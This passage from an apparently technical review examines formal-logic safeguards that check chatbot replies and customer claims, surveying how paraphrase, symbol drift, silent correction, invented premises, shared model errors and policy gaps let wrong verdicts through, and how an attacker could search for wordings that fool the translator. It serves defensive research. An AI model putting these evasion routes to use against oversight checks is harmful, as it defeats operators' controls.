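Here *V* is the set of concepts, |V| is their number, and f(v) is the set of symbols the translator used for concept *v*. A score of 0 means no drift. If the translator uses two symbols for one of a message's three concepts and one for each of the others, the score is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. GPT-4's average was close to 0 on the original problems and about 0.41 on the reworded ones, or roughly four surplus symbols for every ten concepts.

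The score counts only cases where the translator uses different symbols for the same concept. A translator that used the same symbol for all concepts would also score 0, even though its output wouldn't distinguish cancelled flights from flown ones. For a strict gate, merging different concepts is the more dangerous mistake, because it can create entailments that the text doesn't support.

Most of the new errors were logical rather than syntactic. *Student(x)* and *Pupil(x)* are both well-formed, so the solver accepts them but treats them as unrelated, and it produces no error message to trigger a repair. This probably explains why Logic-LM++, an extension of Logic-LM that revises its own translations in several steps, scored only about 59 percent with GPT-4 on the reworded problems, compared with 57 percent for direct translation.

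One dataset was an exception. Its solver requires the translator to define every variable before using it, so the program often crashed when the model created a second name for an existing concept. A fixed vocabulary can also make translation failures detectable. Amazon's translators must use the policy's own variables, so they can't add *usedHalfTheTicket* beside *flownPart*. An unfamiliar phrase should then end up as untranslated text, which the application can detect, but the translators may instead assign it to the wrong variable or drop it without notice.

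*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) at first seems to contradict these results. It tested LINC, one of the 2023 pipelines, on 81 problems in which earlier researchers had replaced the main nouns with implausible ones. The logic stayed the same, but the sentences no longer matched anything a model was likely to have read. With five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, LINC's accuracy changed by less than five percentage points. When the models answered directly, without a solver, their accuracy fell by 11 to 41 points.

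Bansal and colleagues' problems replace a noun consistently, so a translator that copies the new word still produces matching symbols, and the sentences' plausibility doesn't affect the solver. SoLT replaces different mentions of one concept with different words, so the translator must recognize that they refer to the same concept. A symbolic checker thus protects against strange content but not against varied wording. However, LINC with the largest model solved only 70 percent of the original problems, while the same model reasoning step by step in words solved 89 percent and was just as stable. The study had 81 problems, so it could have missed a small effect.

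### A table of concepts as a remedy

Li and colleagues first tried telling the models to use the same symbol for the same concept, with examples. This made no significant difference. Their more successful method, MenTaL, makes the model build a table while it translates. Each row lists the expressions for one concept and the symbol they share. When a new expression comes up, the model has three options:

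- If the concept is new, it adds a row and a new symbol.
- If the expression means the same as one already in the table, it reuses that symbol.
- If the expression overlaps with an existing concept, it splits the concept into parts. "Popular show" becomes *Popular(x)* ∧ *Show(x)*, so that it remains connected to "show".

Whenever the table changes, the model also revises the formulas it has already written. The average accuracies over the six tasks, in percent, were:

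| Translator | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, with MenTaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 57 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 49 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 37 | 56 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 57 | 31 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 70 | 38 | 61 |

The method recovered most of the loss for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4's dispersion score on the reworded problems fell from about 0.41 to 0.07. The small Llama model often failed to follow the format when the researchers only showed it examples, and its accuracy fell on three of the six reworded tasks. Training it on 600 examples with concept tables worked much better than training it on the same number of ordinary translations.

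In a manual analysis, about half of the errors disappeared because the symbols had become consistent. Most of the remaining errors had other causes, mainly the models misreading the logical relation between concepts. Consistent symbols don't correct a translation that uses "and" where it should use "if". MenTaL also uses 1.3 times as many input tokens and 2.1 times as many output tokens as direct translation.

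MenTaL's resistance to a deliberate attacker is unknown. It uses a language model to identify expressions that mean the same thing, and a user who wants a favourable ruling could look for wordings that make the model merge two different concepts. The merged row would carry the same mistake into all the formulas. For a policy with a fixed list of variables, experts can prepare part of the table beforehand, for example by listing common expressions for *flownPart* in that variable's description.

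### Paraphrase tests on newer models

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are old, and newer models may well be better at recognizing that two phrases mean the same thing. The tests on 2026 models mostly concern mathematics, where the translator has to write Lean. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had already found that close paraphrases changed both the meaning of the output and whether it compiled, meaning that the proof checker (Lean or Isabelle) accepted it as well-formed.

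In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reworded theorem statements using fixed rules, such as changing "if … then" to "whenever", and compared the Lean 4 translations before and after. The two translations agreed in only 19 to 56 percent of pairs across GPT-5.4, three other OpenAI models and three small specialized ones. Repeating an identical request gave identical output, so the differences came from the wording.

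Those percentages are hard to reconcile with another of their results. A pair counts as agreeing only if both translations compile, but for the OpenAI models both compiled in just 7 to 21 percent of pairs. The exact rate of agreement is therefore uncertain. It is clearer that when both translations compiled, they usually meant the same thing. Rewording mostly produced invalid code, for instance by leading the model to use a library name that doesn't exist.

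Invalid code is better for a checker than a wrong formula because the failure is visible. But if the application fails open, a user could bypass the check by finding wordings that break the translation.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, had seven models translate theorem statements and whole proofs, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. On one set of competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced fully correct translations between 17.2 and 22.5 percent of the time, depending on the wording. Whether a paraphrase helped or hurt depended on the model and the dataset. ProofBridge, a small model trained for this task, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about four points on the original wording but lost to it on all four paraphrases.

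These tests show that newer models are still sensitive to wording. They are weak evidence of how sensitive models are in policy checking, because writing a complete Lean proof is much harder than deciding whether a passenger has flown. None repeats SoLT's test of matching many expressions to one concept.

### When the translator corrects a mistake

A translator sometimes corrects an error in the text instead of preserving it. Gui and colleagues tested for this by changing a single number, symbol or step. In one illustration, the altered proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 instead of 2x = 14. A faithful translation would keep the 16 so that the checker could reject it. When the researchers changed a number inside a proof from the competition set, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 95.9 percent of the cases where they could tell which version it had used. Even when they changed the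 theorem statement, it restored the original in 73 to 86 percent of such cases.

This habit can cause a false approval at a strict gate. Suppose an airline accepts claims for 60 days, and its chatbot drafts a reply giving the limit as 90. If the translator has seen the policy and writes 60 in the formula, the solver correctly finds the formula valid. The application then sends the customer the original reply with the incorrect 90-day limit.

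In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent correction" for cases where a false input is translated into a true formula. They distinguish it from error induction, in which a true input becomes a false formula, and from semantic drift, in which the meaning changes but the truth value does not. Their test uses 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. A language model changes each step slightly to make it false. A translator then formalizes both versions, and an automated prover tries to prove or refute the results.

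If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning. This method needs no human-written reference translation. It tends to undercount silent corrections because the prover sometimes fails to find a proof that exists. It also depends on the altered steps being false, which three language-model judges confirmed for 97.8 percent of them.

All four specialized translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, which did best on true steps, was also the most likely to correct false ones on the three harder datasets. Its developers trained it to produce statements that can be proved, and correcting an error serves that goal. The general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, made far fewer silent corrections.

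In one example, a change to a number had made a step false. Kimina, another of the specialized translators, declared *x* to be a natural number instead of a real number. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so the premises became contradictory and the false conclusion followed. Testing the premises for consistency would catch this case, but not one where the translator changes a wrong number back to the right one.

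Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in Cornish and colleagues' comparison but badly in Gui and colleagues' test, perhaps largely because the tasks differed. Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that compiles, which is impossible if the model must keep and prove a false step. They also used well-known problems that a model may remember. Cornish and colleagues asked only for a formal statement. This suggests that developers should not ask one model both to translate a claim faithfully and to produce something that passes the checker.

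### Assumptions that nobody wrote

An added assumption is the most direct threat to a strict gate, and such assumptions are easy to add to legal text because it leaves so much unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues studied this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a claim, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

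The researchers first had to correct the existing labels, which reflected how a lawyer would read the contract rather than what strictly follows from it. They moved 71 examples from "entailed" to "neutral". One clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". A formal proof that this includes things people say aloud needs an extra premise, that speech is a form of disclosure, even though the conclusion seems obvious. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the labels, and most disagreements were over whether a claim needed an unstated assumption.

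Five language models then classified the examples directly and translated them for an SMT solver. For the translations, the models had instructions to write down background assumptions. The table gives each error as a percentage of all 610 examples.

| Model | Neutral claim accepted, model alone | Neutral claim accepted, with solver | Entailed claim judged neutral, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
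| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 27.3 |

With the solver, every model accepted fewer unsupported claims, and the errors shifted towards withholding approval, which is safer for a strict gate. But the solver still proved some claims that the contract didn't support. Slightly under half the examples were neutral, so the risk of wrongly proving a neutral claim was about twice the figure in the table, or roughly 8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26 percent with Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek's low figure is less impressive because almost a quarter of its programs never produced a usable result.

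Some of these errors came from invented premises. One clause only required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions, further duties to return things, and provisions that would survive the end of the agreement. Many reasonable conclusions depend on assumptions that the contract leaves out, so forbidding all such additions would not solve the problem. In a policy checker, the operator can decide which assumptions to allow and put them in the rules. If the translator instead adds assumptions separately for each message, a user can try to phrase a request so that it adds ones in the user's favour.

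### The average wording and the worst one

Most of these studies measure how often a translator fails on paraphrases that were not chosen to make it fail. An adaptive attacker needs only one acceptable wording of a particular request that makes the translator fail. The share of requests with at least one such wording can be much higher than the failure rate these studies measure.

Suppose a test has ten questions, each in five wordings, and the model gets a different two questions wrong in each wording. Every question then has a wording on which the model fails, but its accuracy is 80 percent in every wording, so it appears stable.

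Real models show a milder version of this. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 percent. The models often answered a question correctly in at least one wording, so they seemed to have the knowledge but not to use it reliably. An attacker can exploit this inconsistency by looking for a wording that the model gets wrong.

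SoLT is harder than an ordinary paraphrase test because it varies the expressions as much as possible. Accuracy fell steadily as more of the sentences in a problem were reworded. But SoLT does not try different versions against the translator and keep the one that lowers accuracy the most, so worst-case accuracy could be even lower.

Searches of that kind have been more effective than random changes in related fields. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) report that searching for a misleading rewording, with at most ten attempts per claim, succeeded against modern fact-checking systems in 20 to 40 percent of cases, compared with at most 3.9 percent for methods that swap individual words or characters.

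Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a model to choose misleading names for the actions, properties and objects in planning tasks, while leaving the structure of each task unchanged. The performance of language models on these tasks fell by more than 70 percent, much further than with randomly chosen names. A symbolic planner would have been unaffected, since it doesn't use the meanings of names.

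Neither result gives a failure rate for translation to a symbolic checker. The fact-checking systems compare a claim with written evidence and have no formal rules. In the planning study, the model does the planning itself, and the attacker can rename everything in the task, whereas an airline passenger controls only the message. Still, the results show that a low failure rate on random changes is poor evidence that the rate will stay low when an attacker searches for changes that cause failures.

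Few studies measure how rewording affects the pipelines themselves. Gui and colleagues do not test paraphrases designed to defeat a particular model, leaving that to future work. Dantas and colleagues describe adversarial evaluation of verification and enforcement systems as "systematically absent from the literature". A direct test would take requests that a policy forbids, let an attacker search for truthful rewordings within a fixed number of attempts, and count how many the checker finds "valid". It would also need to count "satisfiable" and untranslated results separately, because a lenient gate lets those through too.

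## Which safeguards catch a wrong translation?

The solver can't check whether a formula is faithful to the original text, so a safeguard has to compare the formula with something else, such as a second translation, a grammar of English, or what the writer meant. Each comparison misses some errors, and an attacker can try to cause those errors. A designer can also avoid the problem by replacing free text with a form.

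### Translating there and back

Round-trip checking tests a translation without needing a reference translation from an expert. A language model translates a text into a formula, the formula back into words, and those words into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. When the two formulas differed, a language model diagnosed which step had gone wrong, and the system repaired that step and reran the later ones, up to three times. As a separate test, the researchers compared each rule with its back-translation, using a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They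 counted a rule as having drifted if this model found the two texts contradictory or unrelated.

| Rules and model | Passed without repair | Passed after repair | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
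| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules that failed the check had drifted about twice as often as rules that passed, so the check is somewhat informative. But most rules passed, including 57 of the 80 flagged as drifted in the four runs. Some of the 80 are probably false alarms, because the comparison model is unreliable on legal text.

The check misses so much because it doesn't compare either formula with the original text. If *F* is the first formula, the second is *T*(*B*(*F*)), where *B* puts a formula into words and *T* translates words into a formula. Suppose the translator drops the condition from "passengers who haven't flown get a refund". The back-translation reads "passengers get a refund", the second formula matches the first, and the check passes. The check probably works as well as it does because a rule that is hard to translate the first time is also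 hard to translate the second time, so the two formulas can differ.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) provides direct evidence of this weakness. Clark and Katz took correct formulas, introduced one error into each, and ran several checks on the results. On two sets of simple English sentences, the round-trip check accepted at least 90 percent of the correct formulas but rejected only 22 and 16 percent of the wrong ones. On a third set, with longer sentences, it rejected nearly everything, including 99 percent of the correct formulas. The translators were small models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Stronger ones might lose fewer correct formulas, but they would also preserve the wrong ones more reliably.

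Repair makes the pass rate harder to interpret. In the traffic runs with Claude, the system traced the error to the first translation in only a quarter of its diagnoses. In the other cases, it changed the back-translation or the second formula and left the first formula, which a checker would use, unchanged. Part of the pass rate's rise from 45 to 85 percent therefore came from fixing the check rather than the translation.

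A round trip takes three model calls per rule, and each successful repair added between 6 and 26 on average. GPT-5.2 diagnosed failures poorly, attributing them to the first step in 83 percent of traffic cases and 97 percent of wildlife cases. When Claude replaced it for the diagnosis only, pass rates rose to 91 and 95 percent, with fewer calls. This many calls is reasonable for a policy that a company translates once, but less so for every customer message.

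A simpler version skips the second formula and compares the back-translation with the original text. In *VeriTrans*, by Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026), a fine-tuned language model does the translation, and the acceptance test measures how many words the two texts share. The paper calls the pipeline deterministic, but the term applies only to the conversion of the formula into solver input. On 2,100 logic puzzles, formulas scoring at least 90 percent on the similarity test were equivalent to the reference 98 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those scoring below 70. But filtering did not make the solver's answers more accurate. A threshold of 75 percent kept about two-thirds of the puzzles, and 94.2 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 94.5 percent without a filter. The only possible answers were "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", so a wrong formula could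 often produce the right answer.

The comparison added less than 15 percent to the running time. But it uses word-overlap scores, which usually ignore word order, so "if you cancel, you owe a refund" and "if you owe a refund, you cancel" count as identical.

Neither study tested an attacker who searches for texts that pass. Such a search looks easy, because the attacker needs only a misreading that is simple to express. For example, "The passenger has not flown" will come through almost any round-trip translation unchanged, even if the passenger didn't write it.

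### Why agreement is not faithfulness

Another common safeguard is to translate the text several times and require the results to agree, as Amazon's service does. If two translations disagree, at least one is wrong, but this check misses any mistake that all the translations share.

Suppose three translators each misread 5 percent of messages, and the system accepts a formula only if all three produce it. The table shows how often the system accepts a wrong formula, on the pessimistic assumption that translators who misread the same message produce the same wrong formula.

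| Relation between the errors | All three wrong | Average number of messages before one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05³ = 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| One error in five has a cause that affects all three | about 1% | 100 |
| Fully correlated | 5% | 20 |

If the translators' errors are fully correlated, the second and third translators add expense without lowering the failure rate. In the middle row, 1 percent of messages contain something that misleads every translator, so adding more translators can't lower the failure rate below 1 percent. An attacker who learns what misleads them can cause a failure with one message instead of having to try about a hundred.

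Different language models often make the same errors in the areas researchers have measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of benchmark results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection and 60 percent in the other, about double the baseline predictions or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better translators may share more of their remaining mistakes.

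Using models from different companies doesn't prevent them from making the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models gave.

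None of these studies concerns translation into logic, so their figures don't carry over. They still make it a bad default to assume that translators err independently. Amazon's benchmark supports this, since three agreeing translations were wrong much more often than independent errors would allow. Checking for agreement is useful for removing random slips, but translators can also agree because the same phrase misled them all.

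### Comparing the formula with a grammar

A check that works differently from a language model is less likely to share its mistakes. Clark and Katz's FOL-Proof uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar generates the possible structures for each sentence, and a fixed program converts them into formulas. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

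A sentence can have several correct formulas. "Every passenger missed a flight" may mean that they all missed the same flight or that each missed a different one. FOL-Proof accepts a translation that matches either reading. It rejects one only after searching all the readings it can handle and finding no match, and otherwise it abstains.

In the tests with one introduced error per formula, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every wrong one. The best language-model judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, accepted 98.8 percent of the correct formulas on the longer sentences but rejected only half of the wrong ones. On translations that small language models had produced, FOL-Proof agreed with the reference at least 99.7 percent of the time.

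The drawback is reduced coverage. Clark and Katz ran FOL-Proof before an automated reasoner, which could answer a question only if every premise and the question itself had passed. All the reasoner's answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 percent of the questions in the three datasets. Both weak translators and the grammar reduced coverage. On one dataset, FOL-Proof abstained on 22 percent of the reference translations, which were correct. Each new subject area also needs its own settings for converting grammatical structures into formulas, and those settings cover only a limited part of English.

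FOL-Proof handles almost no synonyms. If a passenger writes "half my ticket is used", nothing in the grammar connects this to *flownPart*, so a policy checker would also need a table of concepts like MenTaL's. FOL-Proof also checks one sentence at a time, so it can't detect whether the pipeline has used the sentence properly. For example, *refund* is a faithful translation of "You owe me a refund", and it passes even if the translator uses it as a premise instead of a conclusion.

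Planted instructions can't influence the grammar, which parses them like any other sentence. If they make the translator produce a wrong formula, the comparison should expose it. Ambiguity is easier for an attacker to exploit. All ten of FOL-Proof's false acceptances on the longer sentences involved readings that the grammar allows but the reference does not. In five of them, a sentence of the form "some A is not P" passed with the formula for "no A is P".

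Suppose an airline refunds a group booking only if nobody in the group has flown. A customer truthfully writes, "Some passengers on this booking have not flown." If the translator records that no passenger has flown, FOL-Proof could certify the formula and the solver would approve the refund. A designer could prevent this by running the solver on every reading of the customer's sentence and approving the request only if the solver returns "valid" for all of them.

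An attacker could also make FOL-Proof abstain by writing long sentences, which can have thousands of possible structures. This works only if the application accepts translations when FOL-Proof abstains. Clark and Katz describe their set of longer sentences as adversarial, but its wrong formulas come from a fixed list of edits. Nobody chose the sentences by searching for ones that FOL-Proof gets wrong.

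### Questions that separate two readings

When two formulas both seem plausible, the system can look for a case where they give different results and ask the author about it. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) present Monty, a tool that does this for programmers who describe in English what their code should do.

Monty starts with five candidate formulas from a language model and discards any that don't run. A model then translates each one back into words and checks, clause by clause, whether anything from the original is missing or anything new has been added. Monty repeats this check eight times and drops candidates with a low average score. It also tests the formulas against the code. If one high-scoring formula is true of the code and another is false, Monty finds an input on which the two differ. In one example, two formulas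 for "the inserted element will be at the given index" differ only when the element is empty, so the programmer has to say what should happen in that case.

A policy checker could use the same method. It would keep the best translation under which the refund is valid and the best one under which it isn't, then ask about the difference. It would ask the passenger who mentions only a cancellation whether they have flown.

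With a 32-billion-parameter model, 91.6 percent of the formulas Monty returned were correct, compared with 75 percent of the model's first attempts. Most of this gain came from withholding doubtful formulas, since the number of correct ones rose only from 312 to 315 out of 416. Claude Opus 4.8 had less room for improvement, and its share of correct formulas rose from 90.6 to 92.6 percent on a smaller set. Monty's comparisons alone can take 40 model calls per statement.

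The questions contributed little. Only about 15 of the 541 tasks led to a question with a correct formula among its two options. A program that had the correct formula answered in place of the programmer, so the answers were never careless or dishonest. The questions also cannot reveal a misreading that all five candidates share.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 66 deliberately false or misleading statements, but not against an attacker who adapts to it. The models tended to correct the statements silently, writing formulas that were true of the code. Only 61 percent of the formulas that Monty returned were correct with the better of two models, and 23 percent with the other.

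### Asking the user to confirm

A simpler method is to restate the recorded formula for users and ask whether it matches what they meant. The restatement should come from fixed templates, because a language model that has seen the conversation might restate what the user meant instead of what the formula means, which would hide the error.

For the airline, the template could print one line for each variable:

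- The airline cancelled your flight: yes
- You have flown part of the journey: no

A passenger who never mentioned the second point can see from the restatement that the system added it. If the translator leaves the point out, its line should read "not stated", because people notice a wrong entry more easily than a missing one. The restatement is only as clear as the variable's description. A user who has to confirm every message will probably stop reading.

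There is some evidence that asking users questions helps. NL2Spec translates requirements into temporal logic and asks the user about ambiguous ones. Dantas and colleagues report that its accuracy was 44.4 percent without this interaction and 86.1 percent with it. Those users wanted a correct translation, as do the programmers Monty is meant for.

A passenger who has flown the outbound leg and wants a refund has a reason to accept a confirmation screen that wrongly says they have flown no part of the journey. A dishonest passenger will click "yes" instead of correcting the error. Repeated confirmation screens also show an attacker how the system interprets each wording before the checker gives a verdict.

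Confirmation still forces a passenger who wants to exploit the translator's mistake to endorse a specific false statement, rather than just write something vague but true. The airline can compare that statement with its records and hold it against the passenger later. If the airline has no record of the fact, confirmation only deters passengers who fear being caught.

The best person to confirm a translation is someone who would lose from an error in the user's favour. For the policy's rules, that is the company, whose experts can check restatements and answer separating questions before the system goes into use. The best check on a passenger's flight history is the airline's database. The passenger is a good judge of what they meant, and of errors that would cost them a refund they deserve.

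I have found no experiment that tests confirmation with users who gain from a mistake. Such an experiment would have to pay participants for getting a false restatement past the system.

### Replacing free text

A form replaces the user's free text with fixed questions. The passenger answers "Has the airline cancelled your flight?" and "Have you flown any part of this journey?", and each answer sets one variable. No language model interprets the answers, so rewording, symbol drift and planted instructions cannot change the values. A typed tool call is a similar form for an agent, but a language model fills it in.

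This protection follows from the design, not from an experiment. Passengers can still misunderstand a question or lie, and a form has no box for a circumstance its designer didn't foresee. Forms also lose the main advantage of a language model, which lets people explain an unusual problem in their own words. As a compromise, a model could fill in the form from the passenger's message and let the passenger correct it. This would bring back translation errors, but the passenger could see them.

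A restricted language is less rigid than a form. It looks like English but has a small vocabulary and a grammar that gives each sentence exactly one meaning, so an ordinary program can translate it. Restricting only the translator's output is a much weaker safeguard. Software can force a language model to produce well-formed formulas with the right types of values, but "not *flownPart*" is as well formed as "*flownPart*", so the model can still produce a formula with the opposite meaning.

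Dantas and colleagues propose formally verifying the translator for a restricted language. They base the idea on verified compilers, which come with a proof that their output preserves the meaning of their input. A proof for the translator would cover every sentence in the language, so an attacker could not find one that the translator mistranslates. It would not show that users understand the sentences as the language defines them. If a language model first rewrote ordinary English into the restricted language, the proof would not cover that step.

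Such a proof is attractive because it doesn't depend on adversarial testing, which Dantas and colleagues found to be largely missing. They compared seven verification and enforcement systems and found an explicit adversarial evaluation for only one, Meta's LlamaFirewall, which screens prompts, reasoning and code but does not translate text into logic. Their survey is incomplete, since a repeat search found ten relevant studies that the original had missed. They recommend testing the whole pipeline with attacks, such as planted instructions that target the translator and sequences of actions that evade a monitor.

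## What gets through when a rule or variable is missing, and can such gaps be found first?

A form with fixed questions removes translation errors, but it can't account for a circumstance its designer left out. A pipeline with an error-free translator has the same limitation, because the solver can return the wrong verdict on a faithful formula if the policy model lacks a variable, rule or exception. An attacker who finds such a gap needs no clever wording and can exploit it repeatedly until someone changes the policy.

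### A fact with no variable

In its list of things that Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) doesn't do, AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, ARc might find the claim "valid". The rule would be "if *note*, then *late*", and the claim would have the premise *note* and the conclusion *late*, exactly as it would for a student with a real note.

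Let *s* be a complete description of someone's situation, and let *v(s)* be the values it gives to the policy's variables. A faithful translation can record only what is in *v(s)*, and the solver receives only the translation and the rules. So if two situations *s* and *t* have *v(s)* = *v(t)*, and the two people make the same claim with equally complete accounts, they get the same verdict. The rules can approve both people, refuse both, or leave both cases open. If the intended policy treats *s* and *t* differently, no set of rules over those variables can be right about both.

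Editing the rules therefore doesn't help until someone adds a variable. With *genuine* added, the rule becomes "if *note* and *genuine*, then *late*". A student who mentions only a note now gets "satisfiable", and the application can ask for evidence. The new variable is still only as reliable as the source of its value, so if the application merely asks the student whether the note is genuine, a dishonest student will answer yes and get approval.

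ARc lists the parts of a text that it could not translate, and AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends that developers check that list even when the verdict is "valid". The word "fake" might appear there, but most people with a fake note won't call it that, and "I have a doctor's note" leaves nothing untranslated.

### A case with no rule

Another AWS example is a parental-leave policy under which full-time employees with at least 12 months of service are eligible. A direct translation is "if *fullTime* and *tenure* ≥ 12, then *eligible*". Most readers would take the English sentence to mean that other employees are not eligible, but the formula allows either outcome for them. For example, a full-time employee with three months of service could be eligible or ineligible.

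If that employee claims to be eligible, the verdict is "satisfiable", so a strict gate withholds approval and a lenient gate lets the claim through. In general, leaving out a rule, like leaving out a premise, can't make a new conclusion provable unless the omission hides a contradiction.

A missing variable tends to be worse for a strict gate than a missing rule, because it often leaves a rule without one of its conditions. A rule shortened this way, such as "If *note*, then *late*", is stronger than the intended rule, so it proves more than it should.

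### An exception that vanishes or collides

An and colleagues found a third kind of omission when they formalized Ryanair's refund policy. Near its start, the document refuses refunds to anyone whose flight operated but who didn't travel. Much later, it lists special circumstances in which such passengers may get a refund after all. ARc translated the two passages separately and failed to connect them. In simplified form, the result was:

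- Rule A: if *operated* and not *travelled*, then not *refund*.
- Rule B: if *deniedBoarding*, then *refund*.

A passenger the airline turned away at the gate meets both rules' conditions. When the researchers used ARc to check a chatbot's correct answer that this passenger was eligible, it returned "impossible".

A simple consistency test on the rules would not have found the problem, because both rules can be true together as long as no such passenger exists. The rules falsely imply that nobody ever misses an operating flight because the airline denied them boarding, and the solver can draw further conclusions from this. Given only *deniedBoarding* and not *travelled*, it derives *refund* from Rule B, and then derives from Rule A that the flight did not operate. If another rule promised compensation for flights that didn't operate, the solver would also prove that the passenger was owed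 compensation.

A collision also lets users choose the outcome by choosing what to mention. Suppose an airline has one rule that grants refunds for cancelled flights and another that refuses them to anyone who has accepted a voucher. A passenger who mentions both facts gets "impossible", while one who mentions only the cancellation gets "valid". The correct rule is "if *cancelled* and not *voucher*, then *refund*". With that rule, the second passenger would get "satisfiable" and a question about vouchers.

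If the exception is missing altogether, the effect depends on what it did. The airline wrongly refuses to pay passengers it has turned away if Rule B is missing, and wrongly pays people who have already taken a voucher if the voucher rule is missing. Some languages for formalizing law, such as Catala, have a built-in way to attach exceptions to a general rule, which makes it harder for the two to become separated.

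### Specifications that passed their checks

Audits in programming and mathematics show how long such errors can go unnoticed. CLEVER is a collection of 161 programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description and a human-written formal specification. A program passes if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets the specification.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, write their own specifications from the English descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the official ones. When a proof failed, the agent had to explain why, with arguments or a counterexample. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 official specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error was a mistake in writing Lean, such as using "and" where the specification needed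 "if … then". Most of the others involved misreading the English.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of these errors. For most of the rest, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. Claude did this on 34 tasks, about a third of the 104 for which it completed a proof. Some of those programs may still do what the English describes, but the proofs don't show this. Agents were more likely to complete such a proof when the error weakened the specification, since a weaker specification is easier to meet.

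Comparing two separately written specifications found far more errors than earlier researchers' automatically generated tests, which flagged only 18 tasks. But the comparison counts two specifications as equivalent when no program can satisfy either one, and Claude proved two such equivalences. In 13 other tasks, the English could be read in more than one way, so a mismatch did not mean that either specification was wrong.

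In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean theorems. They wrote programs that scan formal statements for known traps and ran them on 13 released versions, which contained about 10,000 problems in total, many of them duplicates. The scan produced 4,833 warnings. Most mark risky patterns that may be harmless, but 398 were mechanically confirmed as defects, for example by a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of these defects were axioms, all in one collection, that a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

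The premises of one of the defective problems required a sequence to have no shorter period, but under the formal definition a shorter one always existed. The premises therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

Scans of this kind can't detect whether a statement omits a condition its author intended. The researchers tested language models on this task, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the defects, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to sort through them. A suspiciously easy proof can also reveal an omission. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case in which the formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof.

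These error rates don't apply directly to business policies, which use simpler logic but vaguer language. But half of the CLEVER specifications were wrong even though each describes a single function, so a policy model that a language model has drafted from a long document is likely to have gaps.

### Searching a policy with a solver

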